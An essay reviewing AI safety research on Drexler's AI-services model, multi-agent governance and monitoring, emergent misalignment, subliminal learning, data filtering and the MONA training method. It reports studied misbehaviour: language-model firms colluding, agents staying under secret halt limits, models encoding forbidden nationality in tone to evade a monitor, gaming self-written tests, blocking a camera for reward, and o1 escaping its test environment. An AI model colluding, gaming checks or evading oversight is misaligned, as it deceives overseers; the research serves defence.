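Market design gets the most attention. Agents would work apart from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, and everything going in or out would pass through a monitored gate. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. If transactions suddenly multiplied, automatic circuit breakers could slow particular agents or pause nearly everything.

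Fees would make agents pay for the trouble they cause others. Suppose many agents look up information in a shared database, and one agent fills it with summaries that repeat what is already there. Searches become slower and less accurate for everyone. The operator could charge a high fee for adding material that is 95% redundant and a low fee for adding something new and verifiable. Tomašev and colleagues concede that redundancy is sometimes useful, so each kind of database would need its own way of estimating what new material is worth.

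They acknowledge two problems with the market. Agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, but every channel they use to do so could also let something dangerous out. People could check important outputs before release, but a very capable group of agents might manipulate the checkers or produce more than they can read. Safer agents may also lose customers because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that lets an agent charge more, which works only if buyers care about the certificate and the certifier can estimate the risk.

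Tomašev and colleagues keep all of baseline agent safety, which is mostly familiar work on single systems. Every agent must still be aligned, and current training methods may need to change because they were designed for agents that interact with users rather than with other agents. Shutdown also becomes harder, because stopping an orchestrator achieves little if it has already handed subtasks to twenty other agents. Somebody therefore has to track every task it has delegated. The market, the monitoring and the outside rules add to this work on individual systems rather than replace it.

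Monitoring is meant to catch what the other measures miss. Agents may learn to stay just below a known limit for triggering a halt, so the operator would keep some limits secret and change them. Testers would attack groups of agents as well as single ones. After an accident, investigators would use standardised logs of instructions, tool use and outputs to trace the harm back through a chain of agents.

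For harm that no single agent caused, Tomašev and colleagues draw on company law, which can hold a firm liable as one legal person without singling out an employee. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. However, the layers need some central machinery, and a powerful company, or the patchwork itself, might take control of it and switch the safeguards off or turn them against others.

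Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one event in 10,000 gets past all four. If they all miss the same events, one in ten gets past. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a group may be copies of one base model, which they count as an advantage because copies are less likely to work against each other. But if the AI overseers are also copies of that model, they may miss the same problems the agents miss.

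Despite all this extra work, Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable system, because regulators can observe dealings between agents more easily than what happens inside a single system. This view is close to Drexler's. Their paper offers an argument and a research plan but no experiments, and they say many of the measures still need to be developed in practice.

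### Rules that don't depend on an agent's motives

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) offer their framework as an answer to that call for research, but they trust the agents less. They argue that capable models may acquire aims their developers never intended, ignore safety instructions that get in the way, and drift into collusion with other agents. So they want outside rules that make good behaviour worthwhile for an agent, whatever its motives.

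They write the rules as a "governance graph", a public map of the statuses an agent can have and how it can move between them. In one version, an agent begins as active, and repeated violations lead to a warning, then a fine, then suspension. Good behaviour returns it to active. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in public records such as action logs, and another called the Controller applies the penalty that the graph prescribes. Written instructions to an AI model usually list what it must not do, and the graph adds the consequences of doing it.

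The penalty has to outweigh the gain. In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) give the condition as

*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding. If colluding earns a firm an extra 100 per round and the firm has a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty must cost at least 400. The formula counts only one round's profit. If the Oracle needs ten rounds to gather evidence, the firm has collected 1,000 by then, and a penalty of 400 no longer deters it.

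Pierucci and colleagues also claim that their approach saves work as the number of agents grows. Checking agents directly means checking every pair as well, because two agents that are safe alone may misbehave together. *N* agents form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents make 45 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. Under their approach, the graph needs checking only once, and monitoring work then grows in proportion to the number of agents.

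This comparison is too favourable. Collusion takes place between agents, so an Oracle that looks for it must compare their behaviour, and it still has to monitor some of the pairs. Somebody also has to design the graph. Pierucci and colleagues say that their approach moves the alignment problem from designing agents to designing institutions. They describe the number of possible graphs as combinatorially large and expect markets, online forums and shared resources to need different graphs.

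The governance graph has had a direct test, unlike the four layers as a whole. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. The more they made of a product, the lower its price. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each making a different product. The experiment used three models in six pairings, with 90 runs under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the models' instructions, and the governance graph.

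Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs (50%) without rules and in 5 (5.6%) with the graph. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. With the graph, the average score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), so a fair amount of milder collusion remained. The graph condition combined fines, credits for good behaviour and a notice to each firm every round, so comparing the three conditions cannot show how much each measure contributed.

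The result is good evidence that enforced rules can change what language models do when a written ban does not. It provides little evidence about large populations, where the claimed reduction in work matters most, because each market had only two firms. The setting was also unusually easy to police because the Oracle had access to every quantity and price, and the researchers could calculate how the firms would have behaved under normal competition. Nobody can calculate a similar baseline for the hospital's assistant, and its suppliers would have to agree on who may read all their logs before an Oracle could start.

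## The case that unified agents will replace separate services

Drexler's safeguards, like those of Tomašev and colleagues, suit a world in which many systems share the work. Some critics accept that such a world may come first but doubt that it would last, because they expect unified agents to do the same jobs better. Companies would then switch to agents, so services would only have delayed the problem of aligning one powerful system.

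### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo discussed the services model with Drexler over several months and accepted much of it. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything. For example, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as people do.

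He objects that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Weak services are hard to combine because many tasks don't divide cleanly into parts. Ngo's example was the post he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. The hospital's dose calculator works well as a separate service because it needs only a few figures, but finding out why a patient on nine medicines has become confused may require the whole record at once.

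Ngo accepts that a capable system might have parts, but he doubts that people could specify a task for each part without making the system worse. He points out that if any component that does useful computation counts as a service, then each lobe of the human brain is a service too, and calling components services no longer helps anyone judge whether the whole system is safe.

Rohin Shah made a similar prediction. He thought that, for any task, one system trained on the whole task would beat a structured collection of parts if it had enough data, computing power and model capacity. Harder tasks need more of all three. Companies would therefore use collections for the hardest tasks of the day, replace them with single systems as resources grew, and build new collections for still harder tasks. He expected this to continue until AI was slightly beyond human level and made no forecast after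 that. He also expected collections to cope better with conditions unlike those in their training, which a hospital might value more than a higher average score.

Drexler replied that nobody can train a system "end to end" on everything, because a broad range of jobs involves many separate routes from input to output. Skill in organic chemistry, for example, rarely helps with ancient Greek. Any method that combines skills inside a unified agent could also combine services. They might exchange internal numerical codes or train together on jobs they often share.

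Shah's answer to this is the best support for Ngo's dilemma. The more tightly developers connect services, the harder it becomes to tell what information each one has or to notice malicious behaviour. If a keyboard's spelling corrector and a translator both rely on one language service, and developers train all three together, their results may improve, but the codes they share become harder for people to read. The services therefore catch up with a unified agent partly by losing the separation that made them easier to check.

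Even if the services are strong, something has to choose and combine them for each new task. Ngo thought this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, great skill at planning, access to every other service, and permission to run for as long as its plans took. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too, in which case they disagreed only about whether that version could compete. Nate Soares later raised a similar objection with Drexler. He argued that either the separate services lack what makes intelligence powerful, or one of them contains enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem.

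The dilemma allows a middle range, where services are strong enough to compete with unified agents but still limited enough to check. Neither Ngo nor Soares shows that this range is empty. It is probably wide for dose calculation and narrow for running a company.

### Commercial pressure towards agents

An older argument starts from "tool AIs", which compute answers and leave every action to people. The standard example is Google Maps, which suggests routes while the driver decides where to go. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools lose to agents in both speed and intelligence. (The "want" in the title refers to pressure on their makers and users.)

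The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, improving the AI cannot make the whole job more than 1/*h* times faster. For example, when a person takes ten minutes of a twenty-minute job, even an instant AI only doubles the speed. A company therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI gets faster.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

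One argument is that agents can become more intelligent because a system able to take actions can also choose which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to think. For example, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, given enough data to learn when to hold back, because an agent can always decline to act and just give answers.

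That proof compares results on a task and leaves out the effort of making sure the agent holds back when it should. Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

Much of the argument about intelligence doesn't apply to Drexler's services, because they aren't tools in this sense. Some act in the world and learn by trial and error, and others exist to improve AI. The argument about speed does apply, since Drexler relies on people to oversee applications. Shah thought this oversight need not take much time. A manager could treat an AI adviser as a driver treats a map, following it unless the road is obviously closed. Ngo answered that the adviser would then effectively be the chief executive, and the manager would be in the position of a board of directors.

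Ngo expected companies to go further once a chief executive could no longer improve on the AI's advice. They might merge the advising and acting systems and give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Personalising a service can turn it into an agent without anyone deciding to build one. The more a company tailors a service to one customer, the more the service acts on that customer's behalf. Suppose the publisher's translation service learns the house style, then keeps track of which authors complain, then negotiates deadlines with them. Each step is a reasonable improvement, but the service now has a lasting memory and a client whose interests it promotes, and its developers can no longer reset it after every job without making it worse.

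This pressure varies by product. Customers gain little from a personalized broadband connection, and a company that relies on advertising may struggle to persuade people that its assistant is on their side. A company whose customers pay directly for its assistant has a much stronger reason to make it their representative.

### A plan-maker and a plan-executor

Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't get a dangerous agent by connecting a few services. Shah first answered that limited services would not combine into a system with long-term aims. He imagined a plan-maker that spends an hour producing a plan, and a plan-executor that reads the plan and carries out the next step. Each has a limited job, but together they could handle almost any task. Shah thought the pair would still have none of Bostrom's intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

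Dai asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. Limiting the plan-maker to an hour of thinking wouldn't stop it from producing a plan that kills everyone, or that deceives anyone likely to interfere. A person could read the plan and reject it, but someone in a hurry might remove the features that make plans readable and train the plan-maker to write directly for the system that carries them out.

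Shah conceded that he had said the wrong thing. The dangerous goals could appear in the plan even if neither service had them. He still felt this was a different and easier problem, but admitted he couldn't really say why.

Dai was right about the time limit. Drexler's first step was to argue that a service with a short task gains nothing from acquiring power. That covers only what the service does while it works, but an hour of planning can produce instructions for the next thirty years. *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason to expect trouble in such instructions. A planner looking for the best use of its owner's resources will find that the AI itself is one of the most useful, so a good plan may well give the AI more to do.

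Shah was right that the arrangement lets people inspect the plan before anyone acts on it. Reviewers can look for steps that give the planner more computing power or hide information from the public, and they can ask a separate model whether people would approve of the plan. Shah thought that a unified agent of the classic kind would be too opaque for this and would resist attempts to change its goal. He also doubted that Drexler would call the connected pair a unified agent, since nobody had trained the whole system towards one lasting goal.

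The value of inspection depends on what reviewers see. Gwern repeats a warning from Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety writer, that a summary may omit the one drawback people would care about or make it sound attractive. Suppose the hospital asks for a plan to reduce recorded medication errors, and step 14 replaces a short reporting form with a long one. Recorded errors would fall because nurses would report fewer of them. A manager who read only a one-page summary would probably miss this, though a pharmacist who read the whole plan might notice it.

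Plans also change, and if the executor asks for a new one every few minutes, a review in the morning reveals little about what the two services will do that afternoon. Their combined safety therefore depends heavily on the integrator, who connects them and decides whether to pause for review each time the plan changes.

### Would there be time to prepare?

Drexler expected someone to build a dangerous agent eventually, so his case depends on what people do before then. In Chapter 32 of his report, he argues that services with superintelligent abilities can come before unified agents, and that people could use these services to build defences while no such agent opposed them.

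In Drexler's scenario, AI systems would invent attacks and defences in simulations that deliberately favoured the attackers. Governments or others would install the successful defences in advance and with ample resources, then watch for anyone gathering the physical means to do serious harm. Drexler adds that abilities that would let a lone superintelligence take over an unprepared world would achieve much less if the defenders had them too. He calls the scenario an abstract sketch and leaves open how rival governments would agree to it.

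Dai asked what would create the period of unopposed preparation. Services able to design strong defences could also help someone design an agent, or become parts of one, so agents might arrive almost as soon as those services do. Chapter 32 argues only that services *can* come first. If an agent would let its owner take over the world before the defences were ready, some people would have a strong reason to build one quickly.

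Shah suggested that Drexler might not expect an agent to be much more capable than all the services combined, so building one quickly would bring no such prize. Dai replied that in that case ordinary police and armies with AI services would be enough, and Drexler would not have needed a chapter on special defences. Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected agents to require conceptual breakthroughs that services did not. Shah offered some support for this, noting that the methods of the time produced systems that optimised over limited periods and that nobody quite knew how to build one that planned over very long periods. Dai wondered why that breakthrough should come later than those needed for a full range of services. Shah agreed that the question was crucial and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone.

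Language models have since made the delay look shorter, and Drexler came to think that general agents were easier to reach. *llms as a planning overhang* argues that if language models were used only for planning, agents would advance faster once they arrived, because much of the skill would already exist. The essay considers the odd remedy of speeding up research on agents and slowing down planning tools, so that agents appear when there is less planning skill for them to exploit. This is almost the reverse of Drexler's advice, and it would deliberately bring the danger forward.

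Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a reason to expect more time. He argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the records they would need don't exist. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiating, for example, but very few complete records of negotiators at work. Simulations don't solve this, because it is hard to measure inside a data centre whether a system is improving at the real job. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. If he is right, general superintelligence would arrive only after companies had used AI throughout the economy, where other people could see it coming.

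Reed says that part of this is a guess. If he is right, the delay helps Drexler's argument less than it first appears, because chapter 32 relies on simulated attacks to design defences, but defenders would need real practice too. Programming is Reed's main exception. Code is already text and is plentiful, so attacks on software could become powerful while other dangerous abilities still lagged.

Ngo thought that researchers should concentrate on unified agents even if services came first, though he held this view less firmly than his others. If agents posed a 50% risk of catastrophe and services a 5% risk, cutting the risk from agents by a tenth would remove five percentage points, while cutting the risk from services by nine-tenths would remove only four and a half. But work on services may lower both risks, because, as Shah pointed out, people in a world of advanced services could use them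 to contain or supervise agents. Shah put the chance of getting global systems of that kind at perhaps 5%, though he called the number completely made up.

### What companies have built by late 2026

Companies went on to build something that neither side in 2019 had quite described. In programming tools such as Claude Code and Codex, the sub-agents that take on subtasks are usually more copies of a general language model, rather than specialists trained from scratch for one job.

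In *Import AI 441*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet truly powerful AI as a group of interacting services, where others had imagined an inscrutable independent agent. However, the newsletter's headline, "My agents are working. Are yours?", refers to agents rather than services.

If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that laboratories are deliberately making their models more like agents because customers want agents, and that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. In one of its examples, OpenAI's model o1 got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. In another, an OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Both cases show that giving a model a limited task doesn't guarantee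 that its methods will be limited, but neither shows a model with a lasting goal of its own, since people had set both tasks.

The way models gain new skills supports each side in part. Reed describes Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models. One engineer spends about a week on each environment, which targets a single failure observed in a leading model. This resembles Drexler's picture of development, in which people add abilities from outside, task by task. But each new skill goes into the same general model as the others, much as Ngo expected. He argued that jobs would share so many abilities that unifying them would be more efficient.

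Ngo was largely right about the model, and Drexler is arguably right about the product, since a company can still give each copy a task, a budget and a short list of tools, and shut it down afterwards. That doesn't settle how well those limits hold when every copy can do much more than a narrow service.

Drexler counts such orchestrated systems as services because he defines a service by its task, not its knowledge. A model copy that reviews one piece of code and stops is a service under his definition, whatever else the model could do.

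Drexler's reply also makes the services model harder to prove wrong. Ngo had already complained that "service" was a fuzzy term that might not suit much more powerful AI. If every agent with an assignment is a service, then a system assigned to run a company for ten years might count as one. Drexler's limits on time and resources are supposed to exclude such a system, but someone has to decide how long an assignment can last.

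One reviewer of Drexler's report suggested watching for the point when developers have to give their systems broad goals to compete, as a sign that the services model had failed and the risk was high. Counting copies or sub-agents can't show whether that point has come, because a coding agent that repairs one fault and returns the result is well within Drexler's model even if it uses fifty copies. If a company put the same agent in charge of all its software indefinitely, with permission to hire other agents and buy computing power, it would have a unified agent in every respect that worried Ngo.

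## Does limiting the task limit the system?

A coding agent that repairs one fault and stops has a narrow job, but the model behind it may also be able to give legal advice or plan a fraud. Drexler's case for AI services relies on the narrow job making the system safer. Whether it does depends on what the limit restricts, and experiments published since 2025 provide some evidence.

### One general model behind many services

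In his essay on updating Drexler's model, Matthew Barnett argues that foundation models changed the economics of specialisation. In his hypothetical example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Automating a hundred tasks would then cost $100 trillion, and companies would work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all hundred together cost about $1.1 trillion. Companies would therefore stop training a new model for each job.

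Few companies can afford the general model, so most services would come from a handful of them. Barnett points out that a flaw in one base model could then turn up in services throughout the economy. He adds that a few developers are easier to control than thousands, and guesses, without measuring either effect, that this roughly cancels out the extra danger.

Drexler had already used his example of translation to argue that broad knowledge can serve a narrow task. In 2023 he added that general abilities make focused services easier to build, though he called their focus "flawed, but bounded".

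Barnett and Drexler agree on most of the facts. Like Drexler, Barnett expects companies to keep specialising, because a general model costs more to run than a compressed one that only translates. They leave open how serious the flaws are and what sets the bounds.

### Three kinds of limit

People can limit what a service is asked to do, what it may access, or what it is able to do. These limits are easy to confuse because a simple program usually has all three. The hospital's dose calculator, for example, receives only requests for doses, can access only a few figures, and couldn't write a fraudulent email even if asked.

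| Limit | Example in the hospital | Who can usually set it | Safety work it can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service is asked to do | Instructions tell the orchestrator to handle only prescriptions | The integrator, or whoever fine-tunes the model | Preparing for requests that never reach the service |
| What it may access | The record reader can open one patient's record | The integrator and the deployer | Tracing what a faulty service might do with other records or tools |
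| What it can do | The dose calculator contains only dosing rules | Whoever builds or trains it | Guarding against misuse of abilities it lacks |

A service built on a foundation model gets the first limit from its instructions, and the second if the integrator sets permissions. It usually lacks the third. If vendor 2 replaced its calculator with a fine-tuned language model, doctors might see no difference, but the new version would have abilities that calculating doses doesn't require.

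### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that further training on one task, which is supposed to keep a general model focused, can also change how the model behaves on unrelated subjects. *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks with security flaws in the answers. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

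The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the figure was about 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, asking each to complete 240 sentences. When a sentence began with a friend's betrayal, a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, and a version trained on insecure code wrote about going after the friend with a gun. The comparison with secure code is important because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little.

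GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 open models, three did so in one of their two training runs, and only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both. Those two each have more than 200 billion parameters. The result is therefore more reassuring for a vendor that adapts a small model than for one that adapts a leading foundation model, since leading models tend to be large.

A sensible company would not train a model to write insecure code, but it might use bad examples without noticing. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice, while models trained on correct advice stayed aligned. The wrong advice was synthetic, however. When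 people had written the training material, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So a few accidental errors in a set of old prescriptions would probably not make a model broadly misaligned.

### Why the effect spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment, and the most powerful matched a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

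The effect may cross subjects so easily because a general model learns from its original training text how characters of many kinds behave. Insecure code given without a warning fits a careless or malicious character, so training on it would strengthen that character, including its political opinions and the advice it gives people who are short of money.

Later studies give this account some support. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the sources of persona features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the persona in a model before any narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* adds that models can learn only the bad task, but that becoming bad in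 general is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict emergent misalignment, which suggests that a vendor shouldn't rely on intuition about what a model will learn from a training set.

The account isn't settled. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on minor properties of the training data, and it found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the effect. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to repair a model almost at once, but much of the apparent repair came from differences in answer length.

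If the persona account is roughly right, the tendency to behave badly outside its assigned task is already in the foundation model when a vendor receives it. The vendor's training can strengthen or weaken that tendency, but the vendor did not choose the text that produced it and may not know what that text was.

### Repairs that pass the usual tests

Vendors can reduce emergent misalignment by changing how they train a model. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, because the models in their study mostly learned the task before they became misaligned. On average, the last copy saved before a model became misaligned had learned 93% of the task. They couldn't get copies of GPT-4o from the middle of training, so they instead reduced how much each batch of examples changed the model. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

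Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had less success in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They tried different learning schedules, but no strong run learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. A vendor who needs the last few per cent of performance may therefore have to accept some risk of misalignment.

Training on good examples can help too. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless samples. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that such a repair can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

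A GPT-4o model trained on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was told to format its answers as code, the rate rose to 22.3%. Some models still misbehaved in response to such cues after further training on 10,000 examples of good conversation.

Another remedy is inoculation prompting. Developers add a note to the bad training examples that the bad behaviour is acceptable there, so that the model is less likely to learn it as its normal character. Dubiński and colleagues found that similar notes could later bring the behaviour back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the remedy earlier in training, before a vendor's fine-tuning. In one comparison, this earlier training cut misalignment outside the training subject from 41% to 17%, about as much as inoculation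 prompting did.

These results are a problem for services because a service in normal use receives requests that closely resemble its training examples. A clean result on general questions may be weak evidence of how it handles those requests. Vendor 2 could design better tests because it knows what its training examples looked like. The integrator and the hospital would need vendor 2 to describe those examples to them.

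Limiting access reduces the danger. A dose calculator that can return only a number has little opportunity to give violent advice, even if the model inside it would. It could return a harmful dose, but the vendor can check doses against known answers. The orchestrator is harder to contain because it reads free text, writes explanations and calls the other parts.

### Traits passed on through harmless data

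Checking the training examples for bad content may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pass a trait to another model with the same base through data that seems unrelated, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers that contain nothing but numbers and separators. A "student" model trained on these answers sometimes becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

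Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. A love of cats is harmless, but companies often train a cheap service on a larger model's answers, and a person reading those answers would not see the hidden trait. Distillation, one of Drexler's controls, might therefore reduce a model's knowledge but keep an unwanted tendency.

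Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original unchanged, but it weakened if the addition was too small or too large. It disappeared when they retrained the whole model. In their best case with Qwen's default instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers after training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, up from 8.9% before. When they removed the instructions the student had seen during training, the rate was only 12.9%.

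Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to spread a trait, but it could still happen in services. Vendors like LoRA because it is cheap, and a service usually runs with the same instructions every day. Nief and colleagues also could not test their explanation on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning works. A vendor can reduce the risk by testing the finished student model as well as the data, and by recording which model produced the data.

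### Leaving knowledge out

Drexler's proposal to control what a system learns has fared better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing texts about dangerous biology. The filter that needed the least computing dropped any document with two or more terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. For the final phase, a second version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restore those it classified as harmless. All the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

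The models had 6.9 billion parameters. On one test of knowledge related to biological threats, which did not show them a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, with about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models remained resistant to relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

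Ordinary fine-tuning can also break those earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, but had no effect on the filtered models. A vendor that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore unknowingly remove a safeguard, but it would not restore knowledge the model never learned.

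Limiting what a model can do still depends on limiting what it can access. When the researchers gave the filtered models a paper's abstract containing the answer, the models used it well. A service with a search engine could therefore regain much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence withstood further training combined with a text to read from. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using this weakness in models that stay on the developer's servers. A developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and let only trusted users connect it to a database that has it.

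Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. A model needs particular facts to explain a laboratory technique, and those facts appear in relatively few documents, but it can be rude or try to help a criminal without any special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to manipulate. So filtering is unlikely to remove the villains behind emergent misalignment, because they appear in novels, news and history books.

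The evidence has other limits. The models were small and far from competitive, had not been trained to follow instructions, and were tested mostly with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. It is unclear whether the method works as well on a leading model. Such a model might work out some of the missing facts from what remains, a problem Drexler acknowledged in 2015.

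### Rewarding one step at a time

The first three experiments concern what a model learns from text. Services that learn by trial and error can also learn tricks that nobody intended, because the training reward can teach them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent tricks that take more than one step. The senior author, Rohin Shah, had debated limited services with Dai six years earlier.

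Suppose a job has several steps. Ordinary training judges the first step by its own reward *r*₁ and by all the rewards that follow:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

An action that makes the next reward easier to obtain therefore scores well, even if it does so by cheating. MONA judges each step only by

*r* + *a*

where *r* is the reward for that step and *a* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what actually follows. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

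Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its scores rose while its programs got worse. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on independent ones.

In the second setting, the model summarised each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summary. In one case, a Welsh applicant received a neutral summary, while an English applicant with identical finances received a sceptical one. After training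 with MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference to the model's decisions.

In the third setting, a simple program moved blocks around a grid and was supposed to push one into a hole. After ordinary training, it used one block to obstruct the camera that counted the blocks, then pushed both in for extra reward. After training with MONA, it pushed in one block and finished.

All three jobs are small enough to count as services, and the two given to Gemini had only two steps. Limiting the task and the time didn't prevent cheating. A variation on the loan experiment is even closer to a product built from services. The researchers passed each summary to a second, fixed model and rewarded the first model for how good the second one's decisions were. The first model again learned to convey nationality through tone, even under MONA, because its reward now depended on the outcome. An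 integrator that trains one service by how well the next one performs could cause the same problem.

With MONA, overseers don't have to spot a scheme spread over several steps, but they must judge each step accurately before seeing its results. MONA doesn't prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that contains the expected test answers. It may also lose good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, partly because of this drawback. Their experiments show that the method can work in small settings, but not whether it would work for a service that takes hundreds of steps.

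### What the foundation model's developer must still do

Limiting the requests a service accepts lets a vendor focus its tests on one job, and limiting what the service can access lets an integrator rule out many kinds of damage without understanding the model. Neither limit requires the foundation model's developer to do anything. But only the developer can do some of the remaining work, because it concerns the model's original training.

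The most obvious example is choosing the training text. Filtering out dangerous biology before training takes a small fraction of the developer's computing budget, and every service made from the model then lacks that knowledge. If the developer doesn't filter the text, a vendor can add a safeguard later, but it will probably be weaker. The developer can also check the model's internal features for harmful personas before selling access, which vendors can't do if they can only send requests.

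The developer also has to test how the model behaves after customers adapt it. It can't try every customer's data, but it can fine-tune copies on flawed medical, legal and programming examples and see how far the damage spreads. If it runs the fine-tuning on its own servers, as OpenAI does, it controls the copies saved during training, which are needed for early stopping. It could give vendors those copies or run the checks for them. It could also disclose its fine-tuning method, so that vendors know whether results on specific methods, such as LoRA, apply to them.

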